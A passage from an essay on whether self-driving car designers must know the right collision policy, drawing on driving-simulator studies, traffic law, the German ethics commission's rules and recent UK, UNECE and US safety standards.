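*Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, 2019) describes a simulator experiment very close to the truck case. Sixteen licensed drivers followed an uneventful route for over ten minutes before a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and came straight at them. Barriers or barrels blocked the right side, and the researchers had programmed the brakes to fail, so each driver could hit the truck, the barriers or barrels, or the bus.

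Fourteen drivers braked. Nine steered left towards the bus, three steered right and four did not swerve. Afterwards they all described the truck as sudden or unexpected, and none described the situation as an ethical choice. Pradhan and colleagues then showed them a video of the scene and asked which response was most ethical. Eleven chose a response that would have spared the bus, but only seven had spared it. Half of the drivers had acted as they now recommended.

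With so few people, the difference between eleven and seven could easily be due to chance, and Pradhan and colleagues are not sure the drivers even noticed the school bus. The drivers' own accounts of their behaviour are more informative. Six wished they had responded differently, most of them by driving more slowly or paying more attention. Most of the other ten felt they had no other option.

Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, repeated the scenario with 31 students. In half of the trials they swapped the vehicles, so that the bus pulled out and the truck stayed in its lane. They counted a response as utilitarian if it avoided harming the bus. When the truck pulled out, 80 per cent of responses were utilitarian, but only 40 per cent were when the bus did.

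These percentages are weak evidence of anyone's morals, because a driver who always went straight would count as utilitarian in every trial of the first kind and in none of the second. The students also swerved right about twice as often as left. More warning did not steadily increase the share of utilitarian responses, which was 44 per cent when the vehicles appeared four seconds away, 74 per cent at five seconds and 61 per cent at seven. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choices were not arbitrary, which is probably true, but a habit of going straight or veering right explains the results at least as well as concern for the bus passengers does.

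### Choosing between victims in virtual reality

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people wearing headsets in the driver's seat of a virtual car and forced them to choose what to hit. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and participants chose between them with the arrow keys on a keyboard. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

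The researchers tried to predict these choices with a value-of-life model, which gives each kind of obstacle a single number. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. That difference gives a 65 per cent chance of sparing the boy, using the same formula as the reward model in *The Ethical Decision Head*. When participants had four seconds, the model predicted 92 per cent of their choices.

Sütfeld and colleagues argue that models like this could guide self-driving cars. But a cruder model predicted the choices almost exactly as well with one value for each of five categories: an empty lane, objects, animals, single humans, and groups. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from preferences that hardly anyone disputes, such as hitting an object rather than a person. In a choice between one person and another, as in the truck case, the cruder model's prediction depends only on a slight reluctance to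 change lanes.

Participants were less consistent when they had only one second to choose, and the value-of-life model's accuracy fell to 81 per cent. Trials with an empty lane give the clearest measure of error, because participants had no reason to hit anything. They hit the obstacle in 2.8 per cent of those trials when they had four seconds and in 12 per cent when they had one. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether time pressure had weakened people's preferences or only made them press the wrong key more often. They still conclude that software may be better than people at making such decisions quickly.

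Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, tested 32 drivers in a simulator built around a full-sized car. Five pedestrians appeared out of fog in the driver's path, and the driver had two seconds to react. For half the drivers there was also one pedestrian on the left, and for the other half the left was clear. In the first group, 43 per cent steered left and hit one person instead of five.

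This does not clearly show that most drivers refuse to turn a danger onto someone else, because only ten of the sixteen drivers in the second group (62.5 per cent) avoided the pedestrians. The other six hit five people when they could have hit nobody, which no moral view recommends. In both groups, drivers who steered away and drivers who did not gave similar answers when asked whether vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible. Lack of time is the most likely explanation for most of the failures, although the researchers had also told everyone to stay in the right-hand lane.

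With more time, people usually save the larger number. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) found this tendency in their review of 29 papers, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*. In one driving study in the review, participants were willing to drive onto a pavement to save more people. Results on self-sacrifice vary more. In one study, about 70 per cent of participants sacrificed themselves when five to seven pedestrians were in danger, but in another, with only 15 participants, nobody did.

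Choices made in a simulator are weak evidence of what drivers would do in a real crash. Participants wearing a headset can choose to sacrifice themselves without being hurt. In several of these experiments they also couldn't brake, which is what most drivers do first. Participants who face one dilemma after another come to expect them. Johnson and colleagues mention an experiment with eight emergencies in a row, in which drivers crashed markedly more often in the first than in the rest.

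According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, people make largely the same choices in virtual reality as in written surveys about traffic dilemmas. This supports the reliability of both methods, but it may only mean that a headset records the same opinions as a questionnaire. Such experiments are useful for learning what people prefer once they understand the options, but the results from Samuel and Pradhan suggest that many drivers in a real emergency would not reach that understanding.

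### What learners have to know

Nobody asks learner drivers whom they would hit in an unavoidable crash before giving them a licence. In Britain, candidates answer multiple-choice questions and watch video clips, clicking when they notice a developing hazard. During the practical test, the examiner may ask for an emergency stop, and German examiners can set a similar exercise. With no one in the car's path, the candidate has to brake hard and keep control.

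Official advice also focuses on braking. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should brake immediately in an emergency but try not to lock the wheels. The Code's table of stopping distances allows about two-thirds of a second for reacting, less than drivers needed in the 1991 simulator experiment. The Code also forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency, but it gives no guidance for an emergency in which someone is walking there.

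A practice question for learners in a country that drives on the left is closer to the truck case. In Driver Knowledge Tests' *If an oncoming vehicle crosses the centre line*, the vehicle is coming straight at the learner, who cannot stop. The correct answer is to brake, look for room to the left, sound the horn and flash the lights. Left is towards the roadside, but the question does not mention anyone there, so a learner can answer correctly without considering a pedestrian.

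*How to avoid a head on car crash*, advice from the New Zealand motoring organisation AA, explains that drivers spend years training themselves to stay on the sealed road, until doing so becomes instinctive. In a head-on emergency they usually just brake hard, when driving onto the verge or even into a ditch might save their lives. The AA wants drivers to overcome this instinct by thinking seriously about it, which they would have to do well before an emergency.

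### How courts treat a driver with no time to think

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, make allowances for drivers in emergencies. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, a court judges a driver by what a reasonable person might have done with as little time, even if a better option is obvious afterwards. English judges speak of acting in "the agony of the moment". The doctrine does not protect a driver who caused the emergency, for instance by speeding. Courts in several American states no longer give juries a separate instruction about it, because the ordinary standard of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

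*Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat*, a Hong Kong case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1988, resembles a crash dilemma. A coach crossed the central reservation of a dual carriageway and hit an oncoming bus, killing a passenger. The coach driver said that a car had cut in front of him, and that the coach skidded across after he braked and swerved. The court held that he had not been negligent, because he had reacted reasonably to an emergency he had not created. It did not have to decide whether the people he was trying to protect mattered more than the people on the bus.

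German criminal law distinguishes whether an act was unlawful from whether the person who did it was culpable, a distinction that a finding of "not negligent" can obscure. Suppose the driver in the truck case deliberately swerves to save himself and kills the pedestrian. Under section 34 of the criminal code, necessity justifies an act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. German lawyers do not accept that one life can outweigh another, so the killing is unlawful. But section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert an otherwise unavoidable danger to his own life, or to that of a relative or someone close to him. The driver therefore acts without guilt, unless he could be expected to accept the danger, for example because he caused it.

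If the driver swerves to save passengers who are strangers to him, section 35 does not apply. Many scholars would still excuse him under an unwritten principle they developed for cases like Welzel's railway official. The German ethics commission likewise noted that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably.

The question of excuse does not arise for most real drivers, because they did not choose to hit anyone. The issue is then usually negligence, and German courts may allow a driver extra time to react because of fright if the danger was unforeseeable and not his own fault. Sütfeld and colleagues observe that we generally do not blame drivers who had incomplete information and a fraction of a second to decide. This leniency leaves open whether the drivers' reactions are desirable.

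### A policy made of reflex, habit and training

A car can have a collision policy that nobody wrote as a rule, and in the same sense human drivers have collision policies too. Their reactions depend on reflexes, years of practice at staying on the road, and whatever they remember from their driving lessons. A driver's policy is more like a trained network than a written rule, because the driver cannot reliably describe it. Half of the drivers in Pradhan's study had responded differently from the way they said was most ethical.

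Drivers as a group tend to wait to see what the other vehicle does, then brake, and if they steer, they look for a gap and avoid whatever is blocking the roadside. This pattern is fairly clear, but it is a much weaker guide to how any one driver will react. In Muttart and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of response times was half the average, and Johnson and colleagues note that different drivers often react differently to the same scene.

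Drivers following this policy show little sign of considering who will be hit. People express consistent preferences about that when they have four seconds and two clearly visible options, but with only a second or two, many fail even to steer into an empty space. Human drivers have no known or programmed rule for choosing a victim, but it is misleading to say they have no policy, because their policy for avoiding collisions affects who gets hurt when they cannot avoid one. States have helped to shape that policy by teaching learners to brake hard and keep to the road, probably without thinking of it as a choice between an occupant and a pedestrian.

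## Testing the reply that human drivers have no programmed rule

Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project, gave a short version of the reply that human drivers have no programmed rule in the Daily Herald article *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*. He thought the trolley problem was fun for philosophers, but "in real time, humans don't do that". He said that drivers react in some way and may or may not be proud of it later. Templeton put the reply more clearly in *Yikes*, a blog post from October 2016. If we demand that self-driving cars solve crash dilemmas, he wrote, we expect something of the cars and their programmers "that we don't ask of human drivers".

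The rules we do give drivers are fairly basic. According to Fortune's *Self driving cars the first potentially deadly robots* (2015), drivers should pay attention, stay sober and awake, and not speed, text, or leave the scene of an accident. None of these rules concerns whom to hit. Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, add that developers teach cars to avoid harm altogether, as instructors teach people to do.

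Set out in steps, the reply is:

1. States permit people to drive, and are right to, although no driver knows the right collision policy.
2. Not knowing the right policy therefore does not by itself disqualify a driver.
3. No difference between people and cars makes this knowledge necessary for a car but not for a person.

Therefore, not knowing the right collision policy does not by itself disqualify a car.

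The words "and are right to" matter because a bad practice wouldn't support the argument. A critic could reject step 1 by saying that people shouldn't drive either, but few would go that far. A critic could also say that we tolerate human drivers only because, until recently, there was no alternative. In that case, a better alternative would count against human drivers rather than the cars.

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) rejects the claim that humans rarely make ethical decisions at the wheel. He argues that drivers make them often, for instance when they speed or cross a yellow line to give a cyclist more room, because anything that moves risk from one person to another involves ethics. He is right, and Urmson's version of the reply is too broad. But step 1 requires only that drivers don't know the right answer. We let people drive even though they don't know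 how much risk they are justified in putting on oncoming traffic to give a cyclist more room.

That leaves step 3. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* raises the obvious puzzle of why anyone worries about this only now, when people have driven for over a century and can face dilemmas too. Critics can point to several real differences between a driver and a designer, but a difference defeats step 3 only if it shows that someone must know the right answer before the car drives. Showing that designers owe more care than drivers do, or that somebody else should make the decision, is not enough.

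### A decision made in an office

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) imagines a self-driving car waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit the car from behind, which would give the occupant whiplash at worst. The car is designed to get out of the way when it safely can, so it turns right. The truck continues through the intersection and kills two of the children.

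A human driver might have done the same in a panic, and Lin thinks we would forgive that more easily. The programmer made her decision a year or more earlier, far from the scene, so she does not have what Lin calls the "sanctuary of reasonable instincts". He writes that a court could treat the result as "premeditated homicide" if she foresaw it and as "gross negligence" if she didn't. He described programmed collisions as "untested law" in the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically*.

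Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, imagines a similar scene in a 2034 courtroom. A drunk man has fallen off the pavement in front of a driverless car, which had no time to brake but could have crossed the centre line and hit an empty car instead. The family's lawyer asks the lead software designer, "Why didn't the car swerve?" Goodall points out that no court asks a driver this today, because everyone assumes the driver panicked. He expects the "reasonable robot" to replace the reasonable person as the legal standard.

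Defenders of deployment accept some of this. Templeton concedes that programmers have time to think and that this holds the car to a much higher standard, though he suggests the standard may be unfair. According to Kirchmair, society must make such decisions "in cold blood" for the first time in the history of traffic law, whereas earlier generations could treat the outcome of a crash as fate.

Two attempts to dismiss the charge of premeditation don't quite work. *The problem with the trolley problem*, published in Quartz, argues that the moral difference between intended and unintended harm is irrelevant to self-driving cars because they have no intentions. But Lin's charge is against the programmer, who does have intentions. An article on the legal site LexBlog makes the better point that nobody can program a car to kill, because nobody knows until after a crash whether it was fatal. A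 designer chooses between risks and doesn't want anyone to die. Still, she can predict that over enough truck cases some people will die because of her policy, so she needs to justify it, as does an engineer who designs a road junction.

Lin's two charges also leave out a third kind of designer, who foresees the danger, weighs it carefully and chooses a policy she can defend. Besides, the moral question in both stories is easy. Nobody thinks that avoiding whiplash is worth two children's lives, or that an empty car matters more than a drunk man. The designers failed because they didn't prepare for the situation. The stories therefore support a duty to search for foreseeable disasters, but they don't cover a designer who has searched, found the truck case and still doesn't know what is right.

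Suppose a philosopher has studied crash dilemmas for twenty years without settling on a theory. She drives to work every morning, and has decided that if a truck ever comes at her, she will brake and stay off the pavement. Her policy is as premeditated as any carmaker's, yet hardly anyone would say that she should give up her licence, or that she was more fit to drive before she thought about it. If thinking for a long time without reaching a firm answer disqualified designers, it would disqualify her too.

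The fair comparison is between a company deciding whether to deploy and a person deciding whether to drive, since both have time to deliberate. A critic may object that the designer can keep the car off the road, while a driver already facing the truck cannot. But the philosopher can also make that choice every morning, before setting out.

Forethought usually counts in favour of a life-and-death decision. Nyholm reports criticism of the Moral Machine by the philosopher John Harris, who wants society to settle such matters through slow, careful legal and moral deliberation. People can deliberate this way in an office, but not while driving.

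However, premeditation may affect which policy a car should have. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes a survey experiment in which a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car, which can either stay in its lane or swerve and risk hitting a bystander. Participants judged staying in the lane more moral when a computer was driving than when a person was. One explanation is that people forgive a panicked swerve more easily than a programmed one. Because participants were comparing ways to drive, their answers support braking in the lane but not banning the car.

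Defenders sometimes add that a car that has learned to drive has no written rule either. This does make the car more like a human driver, but its designer can still find out how it tends to respond. She can send an oncoming truck at it ten thousand times in simulation, which a driving examiner can't do to a learner, so she has little excuse for not knowing.

### Judging afterwards and ruling beforehand

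The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving warned in rule 8 that programmers can't readily turn a court's verdict on one driver into a rule for future crashes.

Traffic law often gives little help. Goodall's example is Virginia, where a driver may cross the centre line in some situations "provided such movement can be made safely". In practice this seems to mean that crossing is legal if the driver doesn't crash. A driver can cross and find out whether it was safe, but an engineer has to decide beforehand whether the car needs to be 98 per cent or 99.99 per cent sure that the way is clear, and whether it may accept less certainty to avoid a fallen pedestrian than to avoid a plastic bag.

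Defenders therefore make a mistake if they rely on the excuses that courts give drivers, because an excuse applies to a particular act after it has happened, and a company can't claim one in advance for a product. The better comparison is between approving a car and licensing drivers, since licensing is a general rule that the state makes in advance. A government that licenses millions of people can foresee that some of them will meet an oncoming truck and react badly, and it licenses them anyway. In both cases the state acts without knowing the right collision policy.

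Lawmakers also set general rules that affect who dies. A commenter on an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post suggests that a driverless car could go slowly enough that it never had to choose between swerving and hitting someone. The commenter adds that we don't have speed limits that low partly because we value efficient transport over at least a certain number of lives.

Figures that Goodall quotes from the US Department of Transportation show how such a trade can look. In 2016, he reports, the department recommended spending $9.1 million to prevent one death and valued an hour of personal travel time at $26.44. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

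9,100,000 / 26.44 ≈ 344,000 hours of travel per life.

That is about the same as a two-minute delay on 10 million trips. On these figures, a lower speed limit that saved one life but delayed 12 million trips by two minutes would cost more than it was worth.

Nobody knows whether 344,000 hours is the morally right number, but the roads stay open anyway. A higher speed limit also puts extra risk on pedestrians, as a swerve in the truck case would, but it does so to save drivers time rather than their lives. Goodall gives two more examples of rules that determine in advance who bears a risk of death: the criteria for distributing donated organs, and military drafts that exempt farmers and teachers.

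The comparison with speed limits is imperfect because a speed limit slightly changes the risk to everyone near a road, whereas a policy of swerving sends a car towards a particular person. Some people will find that much worse even if the number of deaths is the same. But this is a reason to prefer braking, since a car that brakes in its lane doesn't raise the problem.

A more important difference is that public bodies set speed limits and voters can remove the politicians responsible, whereas a carmaker's engineers have no such mandate. Kirchmair, who wants lawmakers to decide, argues that companies and private individuals may not make life-and-death decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. He may well be right about who should decide, but a parliament would also have to write the policy without knowing the right answer, so his argument doesn't settle whether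 anyone may decide without knowing it.

Judgements about past crashes can also help in writing rules for future ones. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes looks for the answer in the social contract between drivers, as set out in traffic laws and in courts' interpretations of them, which began as verdicts on single cases. In rule 8, the German commission recommended an independent public agency to collect lessons from accidents involving automated cars.

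### The same policy in every car

Goodall describes a 2014 Google patent in which a self-driving car is in the middle of three lanes, with a large truck on its right and a small car on its left. The self-driving car moves slightly left, away from the truck, which reduces the total risk but puts more of it on the people in the small car. Goodall writes that this habit wouldn't matter much in one driver, but could have substantial consequences if every driverless car had it.

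A calculation shows what changes when every car follows one policy. Suppose designers are 70 per cent confident that braking is right in the truck case and 30 per cent confident that swerving is, and they build a fleet that always brakes. Suppose that out of 100 human drivers, 70 would brake and 30 would swerve. The table gives the number of wrong responses in 100 truck cases.

| Who is driving | If braking is right | If swerving is right | Average, weighted by confidence |
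|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet that always brakes | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Human drivers | 30 | 70 | 42 |

On average, the fleet responds wrongly less often than the human drivers do, but if its designers have chosen the wrong policy, it responds wrongly every time. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst result might therefore prefer the human drivers.

Designers could copy the variety in human drivers' reactions by making each car choose at random, braking 70 per cent of the time. Lin considers random choice for a similar dilemma and finds it troubling because it means choosing between lives without any deliberation. Most people would probably agree with him. If so, they don't value variety in human reactions for its own sake, and its absence is an odd objection to self-driving cars.

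A repeated mistake can still be more unfair than scattered ones, because it may harm the same people each time. Goodall imagines software that analyses past injury settlements to decide how much room to give pedestrians in each district. If injured people in poor districts had settled for less money, every car running the software would pass closer to pedestrians there, even though no programmer intended it.

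Uniformity has advantages too. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a paper on moral judgement in traffic, points out that self-driving cars can pursue ethical goals more consistently than people because they react faster and process more data. Manufacturers can also correct a whole fleet with a software update, which is impossible with human drivers who have learned a bad habit. Nyholm reports two promises of this kind from 2016. After a Google car hit a bus, Google promised to update its software to predict buses better, and after the fatal crash with the white truck, Tesla promised to improve its cars' ability to detect such trucks on sunny days. The promises alone don't show that either problem was fixed. The German commission's rule 11 requires manufacturers to keep observing the systems they have delivered and to improve them where possible and reasonable.

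Correction works best when a crash reveals that something went wrong. Driving into a truck is plainly a failure, and anyone who looked for Goodall's unfair distances would find them in the data. But if a fleet brakes in the truck case and an occupant dies, the crash record will show what happened but not whether the car should have swerved. Crash dilemmas are also so rare that evidence about them would build up slowly. Correction is therefore a weaker answer to critics who worry that a car will choose wrongly between two people. Still, if a parliament or the public later changes its mind about the right policy, manufacturers can change the cars much faster than anyone could retrain human drivers.

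Human drivers also share some policies. Driving instructors teach millions of learners to brake hard in an emergency, and if that advice is wrong in the truck case, many drivers will repeat the mistake. We expect the authorities to check such advice carefully and revise it when they learn more. We can reasonably expect at least as much of a carmaker, but meeting that standard doesn't require knowing the right answer.

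### The occupant's own choice

The German commission worried that a programmer would have made the choice for the driver on the hillside road. It objected partly because a programmer can't respond intuitively to the particular situation. Its deeper objection was that people would no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death, even if the programmer chose correctly. The commission saw a danger of severe paternalism if the state dictated the programming.

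Lin describes a similar case where a school bus carrying 28 children comes round a corner partly in your lane. If your car brakes and hits the bus, each of the 30 people has a one in three chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 10. If it drives off the cliff, only you die. A driver who chose the cliff might be a hero, but Lin thinks it is very different if the car does this without your consent, or even without your knowing that it could, and he calls such a sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not".

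This objection applies only to the person who would otherwise be driving. Passengers in taxis and family cars have always left such choices to the driver, so someone who takes a robotaxi instead of a taxi gives up no control. Pedestrians have no say in either case.

Even a driver loses less than the commission suggests. It assumes that he would choose whether to accept the risk of his own death, but drivers with only a second or two mostly react before considering whose life is at stake. He does lose the chance to decide his own policy in advance, as the philosopher did, and that chance has some value even though few drivers use it.

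Carmakers can restore part of it by telling people the policy before they get in. Lin recommends this, and expects the public to be more forgiving if companies explain in advance that self-sacrifice may be "a justified feature, not a bug". The German commission also opposes making automated driving compulsory, so that anyone who dislikes a car's policy can refuse to ride in it. This answer would weaken if human-driven cars disappeared or became too expensive for most people.

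Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A father can accept a policy for himself, but it is less clear that he can accept it for the baby in the back seat, and he certainly can't accept it for the pedestrian. In the truck case, the car brakes because swerving to save its occupant would endanger somebody else, whereas Lin's car sacrifices its occupant by driving off the cliff. A court might have excused the man in the truck case for swerving to save himself, but he had no right to a car that would swerve for him.

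The loss of choice is thus a good reason for openness and for keeping use of the cars voluntary. It is also a reason to be wary of any policy that kills the occupant to save others. But it doesn't require designers to know which policy is right. The commission objected that even a correct decision would be made by somebody else, and that would still be true if designers knew more.

### Someone to answer for the crash

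A driver who hits someone must stay at the scene and may later face the victim's family and a judge. A car can't feel remorse or go to prison. Gerdes, who was chief technology officer of the US Department of Transportation in 2016, said at the dinner where Lin spoke that self-driving cars shift the error from the driver to the programmer. Under the German commission's rule 10, accountability shifts to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. With so many parties involved, each may blame the others.

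The early crashes justify some of this worry. According to Nyholm, Google admitted partial responsibility for hitting the bus, but Tesla denied all responsibility for the death of its driver. Uber offered Elaine Herzberg's family a settlement, which Nyholm describes as an attempt to evade legal accountability. Many commentators felt that Tesla and Uber had not properly answered for the deaths.

Still, drivers are less able to account for their actions than the objection implies. A court can punish a driver, but he often can't explain why he steered left. A self-driving car can leave much better evidence. Goodall reports that in 2016 California required companies testing such cars to hand over all the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. Engineers can use records like these to reconstruct what the car detected and which alternatives it considered. With a learned planner, they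 may not find a reason they can put into words, but they can rerun the scene with a pedestrian removed and see whether the car acts differently, a test nobody can run on a driver.

A company can also be held responsible for a collision policy without proving that the policy is right. The German commission compares collision-avoidance software with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise such risks. The same test would apply to the truck case. A state can insist on knowing before deployment who will be responsible for a crash and what records they must keep, and carmakers can meet those conditions even if philosophers still disagree about the pedestrian case.

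### What the reply does not excuse

None of these differences means that designers must know the right answer before a car may drive, so the human-driver reply succeeds against premise 3 of the specification argument. The reply does not show that any particular car is safe enough, since a drunk driver is unsafe and doesn't know the right collision policy either. It also does not show that designers may ignore crash dilemmas because drivers do.

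Templeton comes close to that last conclusion. He recommends that people not expect the makers of first-generation cars to put any effort into rare dilemmas, and he calls handling them a feature for version 2. His main reason is the extra development work. Some proposed solutions would require abilities that a car doesn't need for ordinary driving, such as counting the people in other vehicles, recognising motorcyclists' helmets or mapping the land beside the road. Developing these abilities could delay cars that save lives.

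This is a good argument against building special equipment for dilemmas, but thinking about them takes much less work. Templeton does some of that thinking in the same post and arrives at a collision policy that needs no new sensors. He expects cars to stay where they have the right of way, because driving on the pavement is illegal and developers will do little testing there.

Urmson, Anthony and De Freitas all reject the textbook dilemma, yet they have views about what a car should protect first. After saying that humans don't solve trolley problems in real time, Urmson explained that Google's system worked hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and lastly things that don't move. Anthony and De Freitas see no safety benefit in programming cars for forced choices, but they accept that developers may give vulnerable road users priority over parked cars.

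Designers also can't use the driver's excuse, because it depends on her lack of time. Having only a second to react today hardly excuses a driver who noticed last week that her brakes were failing and did nothing. A designer who already knows about the truck case is in a similar position. Kirchmair adds that ignoring a technical possibility of saving lives also means letting people die, so not addressing the question needs a justification too.

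Time also gives designers options that a driver doesn't have. Nyholm recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison, given a puzzle about a single lifeboat that could reach either five people or one, refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Her question is useful to a designer, though not to a driver with a truck two seconds away. Without deciding whose life comes first, a designer could have the car keep further from the centre line when a truck approaches, if no cyclist is beside the car, and drive more slowly where the road is narrow and the pavement is crowded.

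Some truck cases will remain, and a lawyer may ask the designer why the car didn't swerve. She could answer that her team considered it and decided that a car should not endanger people on the pavement to escape a danger of its own. The court might disagree, but it would have reasons to examine. Goodall thinks that a solution need not be perfect as long as it is "thoughtful and defensible". If she answered instead that human drivers don't think about such things either, that would be true, but it wouldn't explain why she hadn't thought about them.

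## Choosing the standard of justification for designers

A designer who can't know the right collision policy still owes pedestrians some justification for the policy she builds. Premise 3 of the specification argument requires knowledge. Goodall's standard, "thoughtful and defensible", is much less demanding, and most governments instead ask how well the car drives.

### Five possible standards

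| Standard | Evidence that would meet it | Do human drivers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the policy is right | A moral argument that leaves no reasonable doubt | No |
| A policy that reasonable people could accept, reached by a fair public process | An open consultation or a law, with answers to the people who bear the risk | Only in part: legislatures make traffic law, but it hardly covers crash dilemmas |
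| A documented policy that is defensible under moral uncertainty | Written reasons, rejected alternatives, and tests showing that the car follows the policy | Hardly any |
| Driving at least as safe as a careful and competent driver's | Simulations, track tests and road data, compared with such a driver | Many, most of the time |
| Driving safer than the average driver's | Crash rates over enough miles on comparable roads | Many, perhaps most |

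The first standard would keep every self-driving car off the road. Applied consistently, it would also ban human drivers and the lessons that teach them to brake hard in an emergency. A weaker version is more reasonable. Nobody should deploy a car that follows a policy designers can be almost certain is wrong, such as choosing victims by sex or social status.

The second standard is based on Himmelreich's idea that a divided society needs a fair compromise. Evidence that a policy meets it would have to include the views of people who never travel by car, since they take on risk and get little in return. The standard would forbid a carmaker to keep its policy secret or to protect its customers no matter how much this harms others. It would permit braking in the truck case, and probably also swerving when the benefit is large, if a parliament had chosen that openly. The standard is hard to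 apply to a planner's hundreds of settings, because a legislature can debate how much risk a car may put on bystanders but not every penalty in a cost function.

To meet the third standard, a designer could write down the moral views she takes seriously, show that braking is the best choice across a wide range of credences in those views, and record the cases in which the car would swerve instead. She would then test whether the car swerves in those cases. A company that had never considered an oncoming truck would fail, however few crashes its cars had. Two companies with different policies could both pass. This is a weakness, because a clever company can find respectable reasons for the policy that sells best, so someone outside the company has to read its reasons.

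The documented policy may be simple. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested giving weight to general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane, and accepting that the rules will sometimes fail. A designer who did this and wrote down the failures she expected would nearly meet the standard.

The last two standards concern how the car performs on the road, regardless of the designer's reasons. A car could crash far less often than human drivers and still mount the pavement whenever its occupant's risk was slightly higher than the pedestrian's, because crash dilemmas are too rare to affect its record much. And a car that couldn't detect trucks would be unacceptable however carefully its designers had reasoned about ethics. The five standards therefore can't all be ranked on a single scale from strict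 to loose, and a regulator can require one standard for the designer's reasons and another for the car's driving.

The difference between the two driving standards is larger than it sounds. Suppose that 90 drivers in 100 are careful and have one crash per million miles, while the other 10 drive drunk or distracted and have 11. If they all drive the same distance, the average is

(90 × 1 + 10 × 11) / 100 = 2 crashes per million miles.

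A car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than nine drivers in ten. The fifth standard would permit it, but the fourth would not.

### What governments ask for

Rule 2 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving allows automated systems to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, in other words "a positive balance of risks". Under Rule 3, if that balance is positive, risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to bar the cars. The Commission recalled that people once feared electronic lifts, which still malfunction occasionally but are now among the safest forms of mass transport.

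Rule 2 compares cars with human driving as it is, drunk drivers included, so on its own it is close to the fifth standard. Rules 5 and 12 are more demanding. Under rule 5, designers must make cars drive defensively and use every available technical means to prevent dilemmas. Under rule 12, guidance on how to program the cars should be as transparent as possible, and a suitable independent body should review it. These requirements partly meet the second and third standards. The 2017 rules are recommendations, although German lawmakers later turned some of them into legal limits on choosing between victims.

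Britain has put a stricter comparison into law. The Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent in May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer with the cars than without them. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain.

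The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver. The department argued against a higher standard, saying that nobody had defined one that could be measured and that it would delay the cars' benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon and crash figures arrive only after the government has had to decide.

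The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, had earlier consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The second standard is harder to apply than it looks, because in the truck case the truck driver is at fault unless the car swerves and a court blames it for hitting the pedestrian.

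The draft principles don't settle the truck case either. Under Principle 6, cars should minimise the potential for harm once a risk has arisen, which favours swerving on the invented numbers. They should also avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, which favours braking if pedestrians count as a group. Principle 1 requires cars to follow the Highway Code, but the Code allows driving on the pavement in an emergency. The department considered adding a principle on explainability but left it out because it thought other parts of the regulations could cover it better.

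The United Nations has also adopted the careful driver as its measure. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to the British consultation, the regulation requires self-driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and should come into force in early 2027. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case, which sets out their claims about the car with arguments and evidence for each. A collision policy would fit in the safety case, so regulators who wanted the third standard could ask for it without creating a new procedure.

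The United States has no performance standard for self-driving cars yet. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the country's regulatory agenda of 7 July 2026 lists an advance notice on assessing their performance. In an advance notice, an agency asks for comments before it proposes a rule. On 30 July (Holland & Knight, 2026), the road safety agency NHTSA announced that it would speed up the work by funding a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND to gather data for the first standards.

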